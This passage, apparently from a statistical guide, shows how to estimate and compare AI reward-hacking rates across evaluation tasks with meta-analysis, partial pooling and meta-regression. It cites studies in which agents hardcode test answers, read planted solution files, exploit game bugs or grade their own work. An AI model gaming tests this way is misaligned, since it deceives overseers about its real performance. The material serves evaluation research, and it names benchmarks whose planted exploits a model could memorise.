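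The interval is for the true rate on a new task, not the rate an evaluator would observe in another 20 runs, which would vary more. Like the standard error in the previous section, it applies only to tasks of the same kind.

The choice of *t* matters with so few tasks. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes it as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in *τ*². Some software uses 1.96 by default, which would give an interval from 0.4% to 96% (own calculation).

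Even with the wider formula, a 95% prediction interval may not cover 95% of tasks. Mátrai and colleagues simulated many meta-analyses of seven studies with an *I*² of about 71%. Intervals from every method except a computer-intensive one based on resampling covered only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average. With the formula above, half of the intervals covered at least 98% of the true effects, but a minority covered far fewer. An evaluator with a single interval from six or seven tasks can't tell whether its coverage is high or low.

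An evaluator can also report the expected share of tasks with hack rates beyond a chosen threshold. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the share of medical effects that are large enough to matter. With the values fitted to the invented data, about 26% of similar tasks would have a hack rate above 50% (own calculation, treating *μ* and *τ* as exact). Most readers will find this easier to use than an interval that covers nearly the whole scale.

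### Tasks at 0% or 100%

Half of the tasks in the invented data have an observed rate of 0% or 100%, so the results depend heavily on the continuity correction. The correction adds 0.5 to each count, which treats task A as if its rate were 0.5/21, or 2.4%, and task F as if its rate were 97.6%. The data give no reason to prefer these values to 0.1% and 99.9%.

A smaller correction may seem safer because it changes the counts less. In fact it pushes the log-odds of tasks A, B and F further out while increasing their sampling variances even faster, so these tasks lose nearly all their influence (own calculation):

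| Amount added to each count | *τ*² | *I*² | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.07 | 85% | 21.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.82 | 78% | 17.9% |
| 0.01 | 2.82 | 69% | 18.6% |

With a correction of 0.01, tasks A, B and F each receive about 1% of the final weight, even though they are the best evidence that hack rates differ.

Analysts also have to decide which tasks to correct. The 2026 review *Prevalence of depression, anxiety, and stress among university students* follows the common practice of adding 0.5 only to studies with no events. If the evaluator corrected only tasks A, B and F in the invented data, *τ*² would be 4.74 instead of 4.07 and the typical rate would be 20.1% (own calculation).

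Leaving out the problematic tasks (A, B and F) would be worse, because they are the ones that the AI model always or never hacked.

### One-stage models

In the two-stage procedure described so far, the analyst first turns each task's runs into an estimate with a variance, then combines the estimates. A one-stage model works directly with the counts and needs no correction.

In the most common version, the binomial mixed model, each task has a true rate *pᵢ* whose log-odds are *μ* + *uᵢ*, with *uᵢ* normal as before. The number of hacks in *n* runs then follows a binomial distribution with that rate. The model can handle a result of 0 hacks in 20 runs, because the probability of that result is (1 − *pᵢ*)²⁰. This is close to 1 for any very small rate, so the result is evidence that *pᵢ* is low but doesn't fix it at a particular value. The fitting software averages over the possible values of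 *uᵢ* and finds the *μ* and *τ* that make all the observed counts most probable.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses models of this type for the scores of AI agents, because normal approximations are especially misleading when many results are at the minimum or maximum. A medical review, *Persistent left ventricular systolic dysfunction at ≥6 months after SARS-CoV-2–associated MIS-C*, had the same problem, with no events in seven of its ten patient groups. Its main analysis was a binomial mixed model, and it used corrections of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 only to check how much they changed the result. The reviewers did not treat the *I*² of 0% from their original method as evidence that the groups were alike, because so few events give little information about differences.

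Another option is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that the true rates themselves, rather than their log-odds, follow a specified distribution. This is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters *a* and *b*. The average rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the intraclass correlation is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). When both parameters are below 1, the curve is U-shaped, with most tasks near 0% or 100% and few in between. Reward hacking data often look like this, and a normal distribution of log-odds produces this shape only when *τ* is large.

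Fitting both one-stage models to the invented data by maximum likelihood gives the following results (own calculations):

| Method | Typical (median) rate | Average rate | *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, 0.5 added | 21.5% | 31% | 2.0 |
| Binomial mixed model | 10% | 33% | 4.5 |
| Beta-binomial model | 14% | 35% | not defined |

The three methods roughly agree on the average rate but not on the typical rate or on *τ*. The binomial mixed model gives a much larger *τ* because it allows the true rates of tasks A, B and F to lie anywhere near 0% or 100%, while the correction fixes them at 2.4% and 97.6%. However, the data are only weak evidence for a *τ* of 4.5 over one of 3, since the observed counts are at least two thirds as probable at 3. In the beta-binomial fit, *a* is 0.18 and *b* is 0.34, which implies that about 41% of tasks have hack rates below 5% and 14% have rates above 95%.

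Because so many tasks have rates near 0% or 100%, an evaluator should prefer a one-stage model and treat its estimate of *τ* as very uncertain. The two-stage method is adequate when every task has a reasonable number of both hacked and honest runs, for example if most rates lay between 20% and 80%.

Extreme counts also cause problems in ordinary logistic regression. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a randomized study of cheating by AI agents, gave each AI model its own term in the regression. Several models never cheated or always cheated, so the best-fitting values of their terms were infinite, a problem called complete separation. The study switched to Firth's method, which adds a penalty that keeps the estimates finite. For the rate on a single task, this penalty is equivalent to adding 0.5 to each count.

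### Pooling effects across experiments

The same methods can combine comparisons as well as rates, and the choice between a one-stage and a two-stage analysis can also change the answer here. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used both analyses in the largest set of experiments on how reward hacking spreads between agents. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents from six leading AI models, where an agent is one model session that submitted work. More than three quarters of the agents were sessions of GPT-5.6 Luna.

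Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong value in its visible tests, as in the earlier example where 2 + 2 had to return 5. The instructions prohibited writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. In the team conditions, an agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions. An automated check labeled a submission accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the wrong one. Most experiments had 84 agents per condition, six on each of 14 problems. A program flagged possible cheats, and language models then read the flagged submissions without knowing which condition they came from.

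Vaid combined the experiments to estimate how much seeing a teammate's accepted cheat increased the odds that an agent would cheat. The pooled analysis covered ten comparisons with 1,779 agents, and its basic unit was one experiment on one AI model. The primary estimate was an odds ratio of 119 (95% confidence interval 72.0 to 197). It came from a one-stage logistic mixed model with random intercepts for unit and problem, which let the baseline rate of cheating vary across units and problems. A two-stage random-effects meta-analysis of the units, fitted with REML, gave an odds ratio of 63.4. Vaid planned the pooled analyses after the experiments, so the preregistered tests within each experiment remain the confirmatory evidence.

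Both odds ratios describe a very large effect. If 5% of agents cheated without seeing a cheat, an odds ratio of 63.4 would raise the rate to 77%, and one of 119 would raise it to 86% (own calculation). Still, the lower estimate is outside the confidence interval of the higher one, so sampling error, as the mixed model measures it, probably does not explain the gap.

Part of the gap may arise because averaging rates over tasks with different baselines moves the odds ratio toward 1. Suppose an intervention multiplies the odds of hacking by 9 on each of two tasks. The hack rate rises from 10% to 50% on the first task and from 90% to 98.8% on the second. The average rate rises from 50% to 74.4%, so the *marginal* odds ratio, computed from the averages, is only 2.9 (own calculation), compared with a *conditional* odds ratio of 9 within each task. The more the baseline rates vary between tasks,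 the closer the marginal odds ratio gets to 1. Vaid's mixed model estimates the conditional effect, within a problem. If Vaid computed each unit's odds ratio from totals over all its problems, the meta-analysis would estimate something closer to a marginal effect.

Gomez's experiment shows a similar gap in real hacking data. Giving agents both a written policy against reward hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests reduced the hack rate from 23.6% (85 of 360 runs) to 5.3% (19 of 360). The estimated odds ratio was 9.18 in a mixed model with intercepts for AI model and problem, 7.04 with a method that compares agents within each AI model but doesn't account for differences between problems, and 5.55 with a method that estimates the marginal effect. The total counts also give 5.55 (own calculation). Gomez attributes the differences mainly to the distinction between conditional and marginal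 effects.

Two other features of Vaid's analyses could contribute. The mixed model, as Vaid describes it, lets the baseline differ between units but assumes the same effect in all of them, whereas the two-stage meta-analysis lets the effect vary too. The meta-analysis also gives less weight to units in which almost no agents cheated alone or almost all cheated after seeing a cheat, because their odds ratios have large sampling variances, and these units tend to have the largest effects. If some had a count of zero, a continuity correction would also limit their odds ratios.

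Vaid also dropped units with no cheaters in either condition, as the analysis plan specified. This rule excludes Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* notes that medical researchers routinely discard such studies as uninformative and argues that this can be a problem. A unit without cheaters provides little information about an odds ratio, because both odds are close to zero, but it does help answer the practical question of how many agents will cheat after seeing a teammate do it. Neither 119 nor 63.4 should be applied to an AI model that has shown no sign of cheating.

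Vaid plans to release the results for individual agents with the published article. Researchers could then refit the mixed model without the problem intercepts to measure how much of the gap comes from the conditional estimate, and let the effect vary between units to measure how much comes from assuming a constant effect.

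## Partial pooling of task rates

The random-effects model describes a population of tasks, but evaluators also need a rate for each task, for example to decide which to fix first. *Complete pooling* gives every task the same rate, which is 29.2% in the invented data. *No pooling* estimates each task's rate from its own runs alone, which gives the observed rate. *Partial pooling* lets the rates differ but treats them as members of one population, and moves each observed rate part of the way toward the population mean.

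Complete pooling fails here. If the true rate were 29.2% on every task, the chance of seeing no hacks in 20 runs of task A would be about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of seeing hacks in all 20 runs of task F would be about 1 in 50 billion (own calculation).

No pooling tends to overestimate the rate of the task with the highest observed rate. That task usually has a high true rate and also some luck, so its rate tends to fall when the evaluator repeats the runs. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for statistical models, illustrates this with the hits of 18 baseball players in their first 45 times at bat in 1970 and their results for the rest of the season. The best early average, 40%, fell to 35%, while the second worst, 18%, rose to 32%. Forecasting each player's later average from his early one gives a typical error of 6.9 percentage points. Using the average of all 18 players for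 everyone gives 4.0 points, and partial pooling gives 3.8 (own calculation, root mean square errors). The last two are close because the players' true averages hardly differed. Hack rates differ far more between tasks, so complete pooling would do much worse on them.

### The shrinkage weight

How far should an estimate move? In the notation of the previous section, task *i* has true log-odds *μ* + *uᵢ* and observed log-odds *yᵢ* = *μ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*. Suppose the evaluator puts a weight *w* on the mean and estimates the true value as (1 − *w*)*yᵢ* + *wμ*. Subtracting the true value leaves an error of (1 − *w*)*eᵢ* − *wuᵢ*. Since *eᵢ* and *uᵢ* are independent, the expected squared error is

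(1 − *w*)²*vᵢ* + *w*²*τ*²

A larger *w* reduces the first term, which comes from chance in the runs, but increases the second, which comes from ignoring what is special about the task. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

*wᵢ* = *vᵢ*/(*vᵢ* + *τ*²)

Statisticians call this movement toward the mean shrinkage. The weight is 1 when *τ* = 0 (complete pooling) and approaches 0 as *τ* grows (no pooling). At the best weight, the expected squared error is *vᵢτ*²/(*vᵢ* + *τ*²), which is always less than the unpooled estimate's error of *vᵢ*. *Aspirin*, a worked example with six medical trials, describes the trade-off as accepting some bias in each estimate in return for more precision.

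With *μ* = −1.29 and *τ*² = 4.07 from the previous section, the invented data give these estimates (own calculation):

| Task (invented data) | A and B, each | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 0% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Rate after adding 0.5 to each count | 2% | 7% | 12% | 60% | 98% |
| Weight on the mean | 33% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 33% |
| Partially pooled rate | 5% | 9% | 13% | 58% | 88% |

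The estimate for task E, which has the smallest sampling variance, barely moves, while those for tasks A, B and F move the most. About half the movement in task A's estimate comes from the continuity correction rather than shrinkage.

### Zero hacks in 20 runs

An estimate of 5% can be reasonable for a task that the AI model never hacked in 20 runs, because a clean result is compatible with a wide range of true rates. At a true rate of 1%, 82% of sets of 20 runs would contain no hacks, and the chance of a clean result falls to 5% only at a true rate of about 14%. Even a task with a rate of 1% would produce about 100 hacks in 10,000 runs.

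The usual standard error formula hides this. With an observed rate of 0%, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* is zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends two replacements, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible. For 0 hacks in 20 runs, the Bayesian interval runs from 0.1% to 16% (own calculation).

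Both intervals use only the task's own runs. Partial pooling also uses runs from the other tasks to estimate how common low rates are, so its result depends on how the analyst models the population of tasks.

### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each unknown quantity before the data. It combines the prior with the data to get a *posterior*, the distribution afterward. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The logistic version of partial pooling is the binomial mixed model of the previous section with priors added:

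- *xᵢ* ~ Binomial(*nᵢ*, *pᵢ*)
- log-odds of *pᵢ* = *μ* + *τzᵢ*, with *zᵢ* ~ Normal(0, 1)
- priors for *μ* and *τ*

The software estimates *μ*, *τ* and all the task rates together, so uncertainty about *τ* carries over into the interval for each task. The two-stage calculation above treats *τ* as known.

In the beta-binomial version, the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. The estimate for a task with *x* hacks in *n* runs is (*a* + *x*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if the evaluator had already seen *a* hacks in *a* + *b* runs. The weight on the mean is (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), which falls steadily as runs accumulate, but the two-stage weight may not. After 200 runs of task A with no hacks, the two-stage method would still give the mean a weight of 33%, because adding 0.5 to the count of hacks keeps the sampling variance near 2 however many runs there are.

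The choice of method matters most for the extreme tasks. This table uses the maximum-likelihood fits from the previous section as the population for the two one-stage models (own calculations):

| Task (invented data) | A and B, each | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, 0.5 added | 5% | 9% | 13% | 58% | 88% |
| Logistic | 1% | 5% | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Beta-binomial | 1% | 6% | 11% | 59% | 98% |

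The one-stage models shrink the estimates less partly because they fit a wider population distribution. But even with the same *μ* and a *τ* of 2, using the counts directly would give 3% for task A and 94% for task F. The two-stage method treats the error on task F as symmetric on the log-odds scale, although 20 hacks in 20 runs are much stronger evidence against a low rate than against a very high one. Its estimate of 88% is too low for data like these.

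### The prior on tau

The prior on *τ* hardly matters when there are hundreds of tasks, because the data determine *τ*, but with only six tasks the prior can determine how much the estimates shrink. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centered on zero, whose scale sets how large *τ* can plausibly be.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analyzing evaluations, includes a worked example with a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 for differences between tasks. This prior gives a 95% probability that *τ* is below 0.98. Gomez's estimate for real hack rates was 1.07, and the estimates for the invented data are 2.0 or more. The *HiBayES* example concerns success rates, and its model has a second component that can absorb extra variation, so the prior was less restrictive there than it would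 be in a plain logistic model of hack rates.

Combining that prior with the corrected log-odds of the six invented tasks gives a posterior median for *τ* of about 1.0, whereas a scale of 2 gives 2.2. With 60 tasks in the same proportions, the two priors would give about 1.8 and 2.1 (own calculations). The effect on the extreme tasks is large:

| Assumed *τ* | Estimate for A and B, each | Estimate for F |
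|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 63% |
| 1 | 7% | 85% |
| 2 | 3% | 94% |
| 4.5 | 1% | 98% |

(Own calculation, using the counts directly and holding *μ* at −1.29.)

Beta-binomial models also need a carefully chosen prior. The Stan tutorial requires *a* + *b* to be greater than 1. That is harmless for baseball players, but it would rule out the best fit to the invented data, where the sum is 0.52. Bowyer and colleagues use a prior that puts 63% of its probability on sums below 1 (own calculation). It is the better default for hack rates because it easily allows populations in which most tasks have rates near 0% or 100%. In a logistic model, a half-normal prior with a scale of about 2 allows large differences between tasks. An evaluator with few tasks should repeat the analysis with half and twice that scale.

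### Checking the fit with simulated data

A posterior predictive check tests a fitted model by comparing data simulated from it with the real data. For each simulation, the software draws *μ* and *τ* from the posterior, uses them to draw a new set of task rates, and simulates runs at those rates. The analyst chooses a feature that matters and counts how often the simulated data sets show it at least as strongly as the real one.

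A useful check for hack rates is to count the tasks that the AI model hacked in every run or in none. The invented data have three such tasks out of six. If all tasks shared a rate of 29.2%, about 1 in 50 million simulated data sets would have three or more. The share is 8% under the two-stage fit and about 65% under both one-stage fits (own calculations, with each population held at its fitted values instead of drawn from a posterior). The check therefore rejects complete pooling and is mild evidence against the two-stage fit. It can't distinguish between the logistic and beta-binomial models, and few checks could with only six tasks.

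### How evaluators use these models

Published uses of partial pooling in AI evaluation mostly concern accuracy or task success. They show when partial pooling makes a difference and how a prior alone can produce a result.

Luettgau and colleagues first analyzed one AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated its accuracy at 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging over all questions would give 78% (own calculation), because most were reasoning questions, while the hierarchical model put overall performance halfway between the two areas. They stress that the credible intervals were wider than the standard errors, but this comparison is misleading because an interval of one standard error on each side covers only about 68%. An ordinary 95% interval for coding would run from 44% to 50% (own calculation), almost identical to the credible interval of 44% to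 49%. With more than a thousand questions in each group, pooling has little noise to remove.

Their third example is closer to reward hacking data. Four AI models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, about ten times each at several levels of reasoning effort. On most tasks they either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model had better estimated accuracy on new data than an ordinary binomial model, and the researchers recommend beta-binomial models for agent evaluations. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including one that resamples whole clusters of data. When the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning moved a quarter as much as those from cluster resampling. This doesn't show that the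 hierarchical estimates are more accurate, because a strong prior also keeps estimates stable.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, fitted a beta-binomial model to the results of 16 image models on 19 tasks. They had only the published accuracies, so they simulated individual answers consistent with them. For the top image model, the hierarchical model gave an average of 68.0%, with an interval from 67.7% to 68.2%. Resampling the test questions gave the same average, with an interval from 67.8% to 68.1%. Each task had between 711 and 73,728 test images, so the task estimates again had very little noise for pooling to reduce.

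The same paper includes a simulation that seems to show a larger benefit, but largely because the priors already contained the right answer. Two AI models answer questions on three tasks, and model B is truly better on one of them, at 52.5% against 50%. The hierarchical model detects this difference, while resampling misses it. The prior for model B was centered on 52.5% and the prior for model A on 50%, each with the weight of about 4,000 earlier answers (own calculation from the stated priors).

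The best evidence for small samples comes from Bowyer and colleagues, who simulated evaluations with known true rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. When questions came in clusters with different rates, only the Bayesian model that included the clusters produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size. This test favored that model because the researchers simulated the data from the same model and priors. When they generated the data differently, the Bayesian intervals still generally contained the true rate at least as often as the usual ones.

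These analyses all rely on known groups. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) instead infers the groups from the text of the prompts. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers, an algorithm clusters similar prompts, and the analysis treats the number of clusters as unknown. Prompts in a cluster share one success rate, and each cluster counts equally toward the overall result. The paper tests the method on four sets of adversarial prompts with two small AI models, sampling each combination 25 times. The method reduced the error on held-out prompts by 4% to 73% compared with simpler methods. Treating all prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

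This method uses complete pooling within each cluster and none between clusters, which could be risky for estimating hack rates. Two tasks with nearly identical instructions can have one secure scorer and one exploitable scorer, and the method would average their hack rates. Tasks with different wording can share a weakness in their environment, and the method would wrongly treat them as independent.

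Partial pooling can also predict results on a new task. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomized 153 novices to work on five laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Few people completed the harder tasks, so the researchers pooled the evidence across tasks after the trial. For a hypothetical new task of the same kind, they estimated that AI assistance would multiply the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. As expected with only five tasks, the interval is wide, ranging from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

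### When rates pile up near 0% and 100%

The main objection to partial pooling of hack rates is that tasks may not belong to one population. The AI model may hack a task nearly every time if the scorer has an obvious hole, and hardly ever if it has none. The log-odds of hacking then form two clusters, and the mean lies between them, where there are few tasks. Shrinking toward that mean makes each estimate worse and could hide the task that a developer most needs to find.

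Evidence from AI agents makes this a serious concern. GAIA success rates had two peaks, and the hacking results from METR and peralice were concentrated in a few tasks. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 AI models one run on each of 38 tasks. On one task, which asked them to certify a model, every AI model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Yet there were only 105 hacks in the whole experiment.

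In the invented data, shrinkage does not hide task F, because 20 runs are enough to keep its estimate the highest under every method. The danger is greater with few runs. Suppose earlier tasks have a typical rate near 2%, with *μ* = −4 and *τ* = 1, and the AI model hacks a new task in 3 of 3 runs. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed population (own calculations):

| Assumed population of tasks | Estimated rate after 3 hacks in 3 runs |
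|---|---|
| Normal distribution of log-odds | 20% |
| Student's *t* distribution, 3 degrees of freedom | 80% |
| Mixture: 95% of tasks at 2%, 5% at 97% | 97% |

Under a normal distribution, a rate near 100% is practically impossible, so the model attributes most of such a result to luck. Student's *t* distribution has heavier tails. It shrinks the estimates for ordinary tasks about as much, but the estimate for a rare extreme task can stay extreme.

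A mixture model assigns each task a probability of belonging to each cluster. Here, a single hack in a single run would give a task a 70% probability of belonging to the high-rate cluster, so one mistaken label from a judge could raise a false alarm. Mixtures also need many tasks. Counting E and F as the high-rate tasks in the invented data gives a 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 70% for the share of such tasks. If only 5% of tasks had high rates, a suite of 20 tasks would have a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a suite of 60 would still have a 5% chance (own calculations). Task E, at 60%, would fit neither cluster in the table, and adding a third cluster would require still more data.

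Partial pooling, like random-effects meta-analysis, requires exchangeability. Tasks can be exchangeable within a group even when the full set is not, so evaluators who know why tasks differ can model the groups directly. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that deliberately chosen or related tasks may need a different model from independent draws, and that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

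Reward hacking rates differ widely between groups of tasks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the hack rate was 30.5% on 20 open-ended research tasks and 2.9% on 18 tasks that required a specific program. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts, had hack rates of 82.5%, 72.5% and 16.3% in its three families. Suppose an AI model hacks a task in none of 5 runs and the prior counts as much as two runs. Shrinking the task's estimated rate toward the average of all 38 of Huang and colleagues' tasks gives 5%. Shrinking it toward the average of the task's own group gives 9% for a research task and 1% for a task that requires a specific program (own calculation).

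Two or three groups are too few to estimate how much groups differ in general. An evaluator can give each group its own mean, but then cannot predict the rate in a new group. Dividing tasks into more groups leaves fewer tasks for estimating the spread within each one. Some tasks may also have no possible exploit, so their rate is exactly zero and shrinking their estimates toward a positive mean is inappropriate.

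Rerunning a single suspicious task is often an easier way to improve its estimate than building a better statistical model. If the AI model also hacked the next 20 runs of the task in the table, even the normal model's estimate would rise from 20% to about 77% (own calculation). Evaluators should therefore publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and rerun any task with a high observed rate, even if its pooled estimate looks safe.

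## Meta-regression and the effect of task difficulty

The between-task standard deviation measures how much hack rates differ across tasks but doesn't explain why. If an evaluator knows a feature of the tasks in advance, such as their difficulty, meta-regression can estimate whether that feature is associated with more hacking and how much of the variation it accounts for. Difficulty is a good test case because several studies have examined it and their results seem to conflict. Most find more hacking on harder tasks, but one finds less.

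### Adding a task feature to the model

Meta-regression adds a term to the random-effects model:

*yᵢ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*xᵢ* + *uᵢ* + *eᵢ*

Here *xᵢ* is the feature of task *i*, which can be a number, such as a difficulty level, or a yes-or-no property coded as 1 or 0. The *uᵢ* now represent what remains after accounting for the feature, and *τ*² is their variance. A one-stage model adds the same term to its equation for the log-odds of *pᵢ*.

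The coefficient *β*₁ is the difference in log-odds between tasks that are one unit apart on the feature, so *e*^*β*₁ is an odds ratio. Suppose difficulty runs from level 1 to level 5 and the odds ratio is 1.5 per level. If the typical task at level 1 has a hack rate of 10%, the rates at levels 2 to 5 are 14%, 20%, 27% and 36%. In this model, every step multiplies the odds by the same amount, which may be wrong if hacking rises sharply only once a task becomes impossible.

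The share of variation explained comes from fitting the model with and without the feature:

share explained = (*τ*² without the feature − *τ*² with it)/(*τ*² without it), or 0 if the result is negative.

For the invented data, suppose the evaluator rated tasks A, B and C as easy and D, E and F as hard before running them. The two-stage method, with 0.5 added to each count, gives these results (own calculation):

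| Invented data | Without difficulty | With difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| *τ*² | 4.07 | 2.53 |
| Typical hack rate | 21.5% | 4% on easy tasks, 58% on hard tasks |

Difficulty explains 38% of the between-task variance, with an odds ratio of 35. Much of the variation remains unexplained, and hard tasks alone range from 2 hacks in 20 runs to 20 in 20.

Huang and colleagues provide a real example of a yes-or-no feature, whether or not a task is a research task. They found hack rates of 30.5% on research tasks and 2.9% on the others, an odds ratio of about 15 (own calculation). They conclude that task structure explains much more of the variation in their suite than which AI model is used.

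Ma and colleagues ran a full meta-regression on coding agents, but none is available for reward hacking. They examined why taking more turns is more strongly associated with success in some agent configurations than in others. The software framework around the AI model explained 64% of the variation in that association, and the model's family explained 10%.

### Few tasks and many features

The odds ratio of 35 in the invented data has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 2,600 (own calculation, using the *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom). The evaluator ran the AI model 120 times, but difficulty varies between tasks, so the comparison is effectively three tasks against three, and more runs per task would hardly narrow the interval.

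A permutation test shows the problem more clearly. It reassigns the labels "easy" and "hard" in every possible way and checks how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the real one. There are only 20 ways to label three of six tasks as hard. In the invented data, the three hard tasks have the three highest hack rates, which is the most extreme result possible. The two-sided *p*-value is still 2 in 20, or 10%, so this test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold with three easy and three hard tasks.

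The share of variance explained is just as unreliable. The six tasks can be split into two groups of three in ten ways, and three of those splits "explain" more than a third of the variance (own calculation). A feature with no connection to hacking would therefore look important 30% of the time. An evaluator who tried five such features would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that explained more than a third. A common rule of thumb in medical meta-analysis is to have at least ten studies per feature, which for hack rates would mean at least ten tasks per feature. Choosing the features before seeing the results and reporting every feature tried also helps.

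A predictor with many categories can explain a good deal of variation by chance, because each category gets its own coefficient. Ma and colleagues had 43 frameworks among 126 configurations, so they used a permutation check. For the seven behavioral features that passed it, framework explained 2.1 to 6.4 times as much variation as model family.

Task features tend to occur together. A research task may be more open-ended than a narrow programming task, take longer, and leave more of the evaluation to the agent. If most research tasks share all these properties, a regression cannot separate their effects. Including every property in the model does not solve the problem, because the few tasks that have some of the properties but not others then determine the coefficients.

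A trend across tasks can even be the opposite of the effect within each task. Suppose the hardest tasks also have the best-protected scorers. Hack rates would then fall as difficulty rises across the suite, even though making any single task harder would increase hacking on it. Medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment works better in trials with older patients, because older patients within each trial may not benefit more than younger ones.

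### Changing the feature within a task

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by building an easy and a hard version of the same task. The scorer, subject and available exploits stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference in hack rate between the versions.

This design is also more precise. Suppose there are 20 tasks with a *τ* of 2, and 20 runs of a task give its log-odds a sampling variance of 0.5, as they would at a hack rate of about 11%. Comparing ten easy tasks with ten different hard ones gives a difference with a squared standard error of

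(4 + 0.5)/10 + (4 + 0.5)/10 = 0.9

and a standard error of 0.95. If the evaluator instead divides each task's 20 runs between an easy and a hard version, the sampling variance of each version doubles to 1. But *uᵢ* is the same in both versions and cancels in the subtraction. If the effect of difficulty itself varies between tasks with a variance of 0.25, the squared standard error is

(1 + 1 + 0.25)/20 = 0.11

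and the standard error is 0.34 (own calculation). Comparing different tasks would require eight times as many tasks for the same precision.

Vaid used this principle in the experiments on how cheating spreads, comparing conditions within each problem before combining the results. *BAITBENCH* varied the data set size within its machine learning tasks, and hack rates fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000 rows.

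A within-task comparison isolates the effect of difficulty only if nothing else that affects reward hacking changes between versions of the task. If the harder version is also longer, the agent has more time to come across an exploit, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of length. The result also applies only to the kinds of tasks tested.

### Experiments that make a task harder

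The most direct test of difficulty comes from Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, who planted exploits in text-based games so that a program could detect every use of them. They made three games harder in five steps:

| Game | What changed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle (guess a five-letter word) | Allowed guesses | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi (move disks between pegs) | Disks | 3 | 7 |
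| 15-puzzle (slide tiles into order) | Random moves that scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

Every game offered the same two kinds of exploit at all five levels: a file containing the solution, and a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read. Wordle, for example, filled out guesses shorter than five letters with letters from the secret word. Five AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in all (own calculation).

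The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. Ten runs give only a rough estimate for any one combination of model, game and difficulty level, since 3 hacks in 10 runs have a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 60% (own calculation). The order of the rates is stronger evidence that difficulty matters. If difficulty had no effect and no two levels tied, the five rates for one model in one game would have a 1 in 120 chance of rising at every step. Ties weaken this argument, because a model that rarely hacks a game can have a rate of zero at several levels.

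Some of the increase could come from exploration rather than a greater willingness to cheat. A stuck agent may read more files, which the standard prompts do not forbid, and the program counts any reading of the solution file as a hack. A longer Tower of Hanoi game also leaves more time to notice the bug, but this explanation does not fit Wordle, where the harder versions are shorter. In a published example with two guesses, the agent reads the game's code, identifies the bug as a way to cheat, decides to exploit it, and then also opens the answer file.

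The main limitation is that there are only three games. The 750 runs can show that difficulty matters in these games, but three games are too few to estimate how much its effect varies between tasks.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes a similar comparison with more AI models, using a standard and a hard variant of each step in its tool-use tasks. The hard variants have two to ten times as much data, misleading extra material, tighter limits on time and memory, and additional hidden checks, but the exploits available to the agent are the same. None of the 13 AI models hacked less on the hard variants, and models that hacked more on the standard variants tended to show larger increases.

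For models with rates near zero, the increases are too small to be convincing individually. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from 0.0% to 1.8%. The benchmark's claim therefore rests on the pattern across all 13 models. A sign test, which counts how many models' rates rose and how many fell, gives a *p*-value below 0.001. That *p*-value somewhat overstates the evidence if any model's rate didn't change, because a sign test normally excludes ties. The models also faced the same tasks, so one unusual step could have pushed several of their rates in the same direction. Still, no model's rate decreased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that difficulty reduces hacking when the exploits stay the same.

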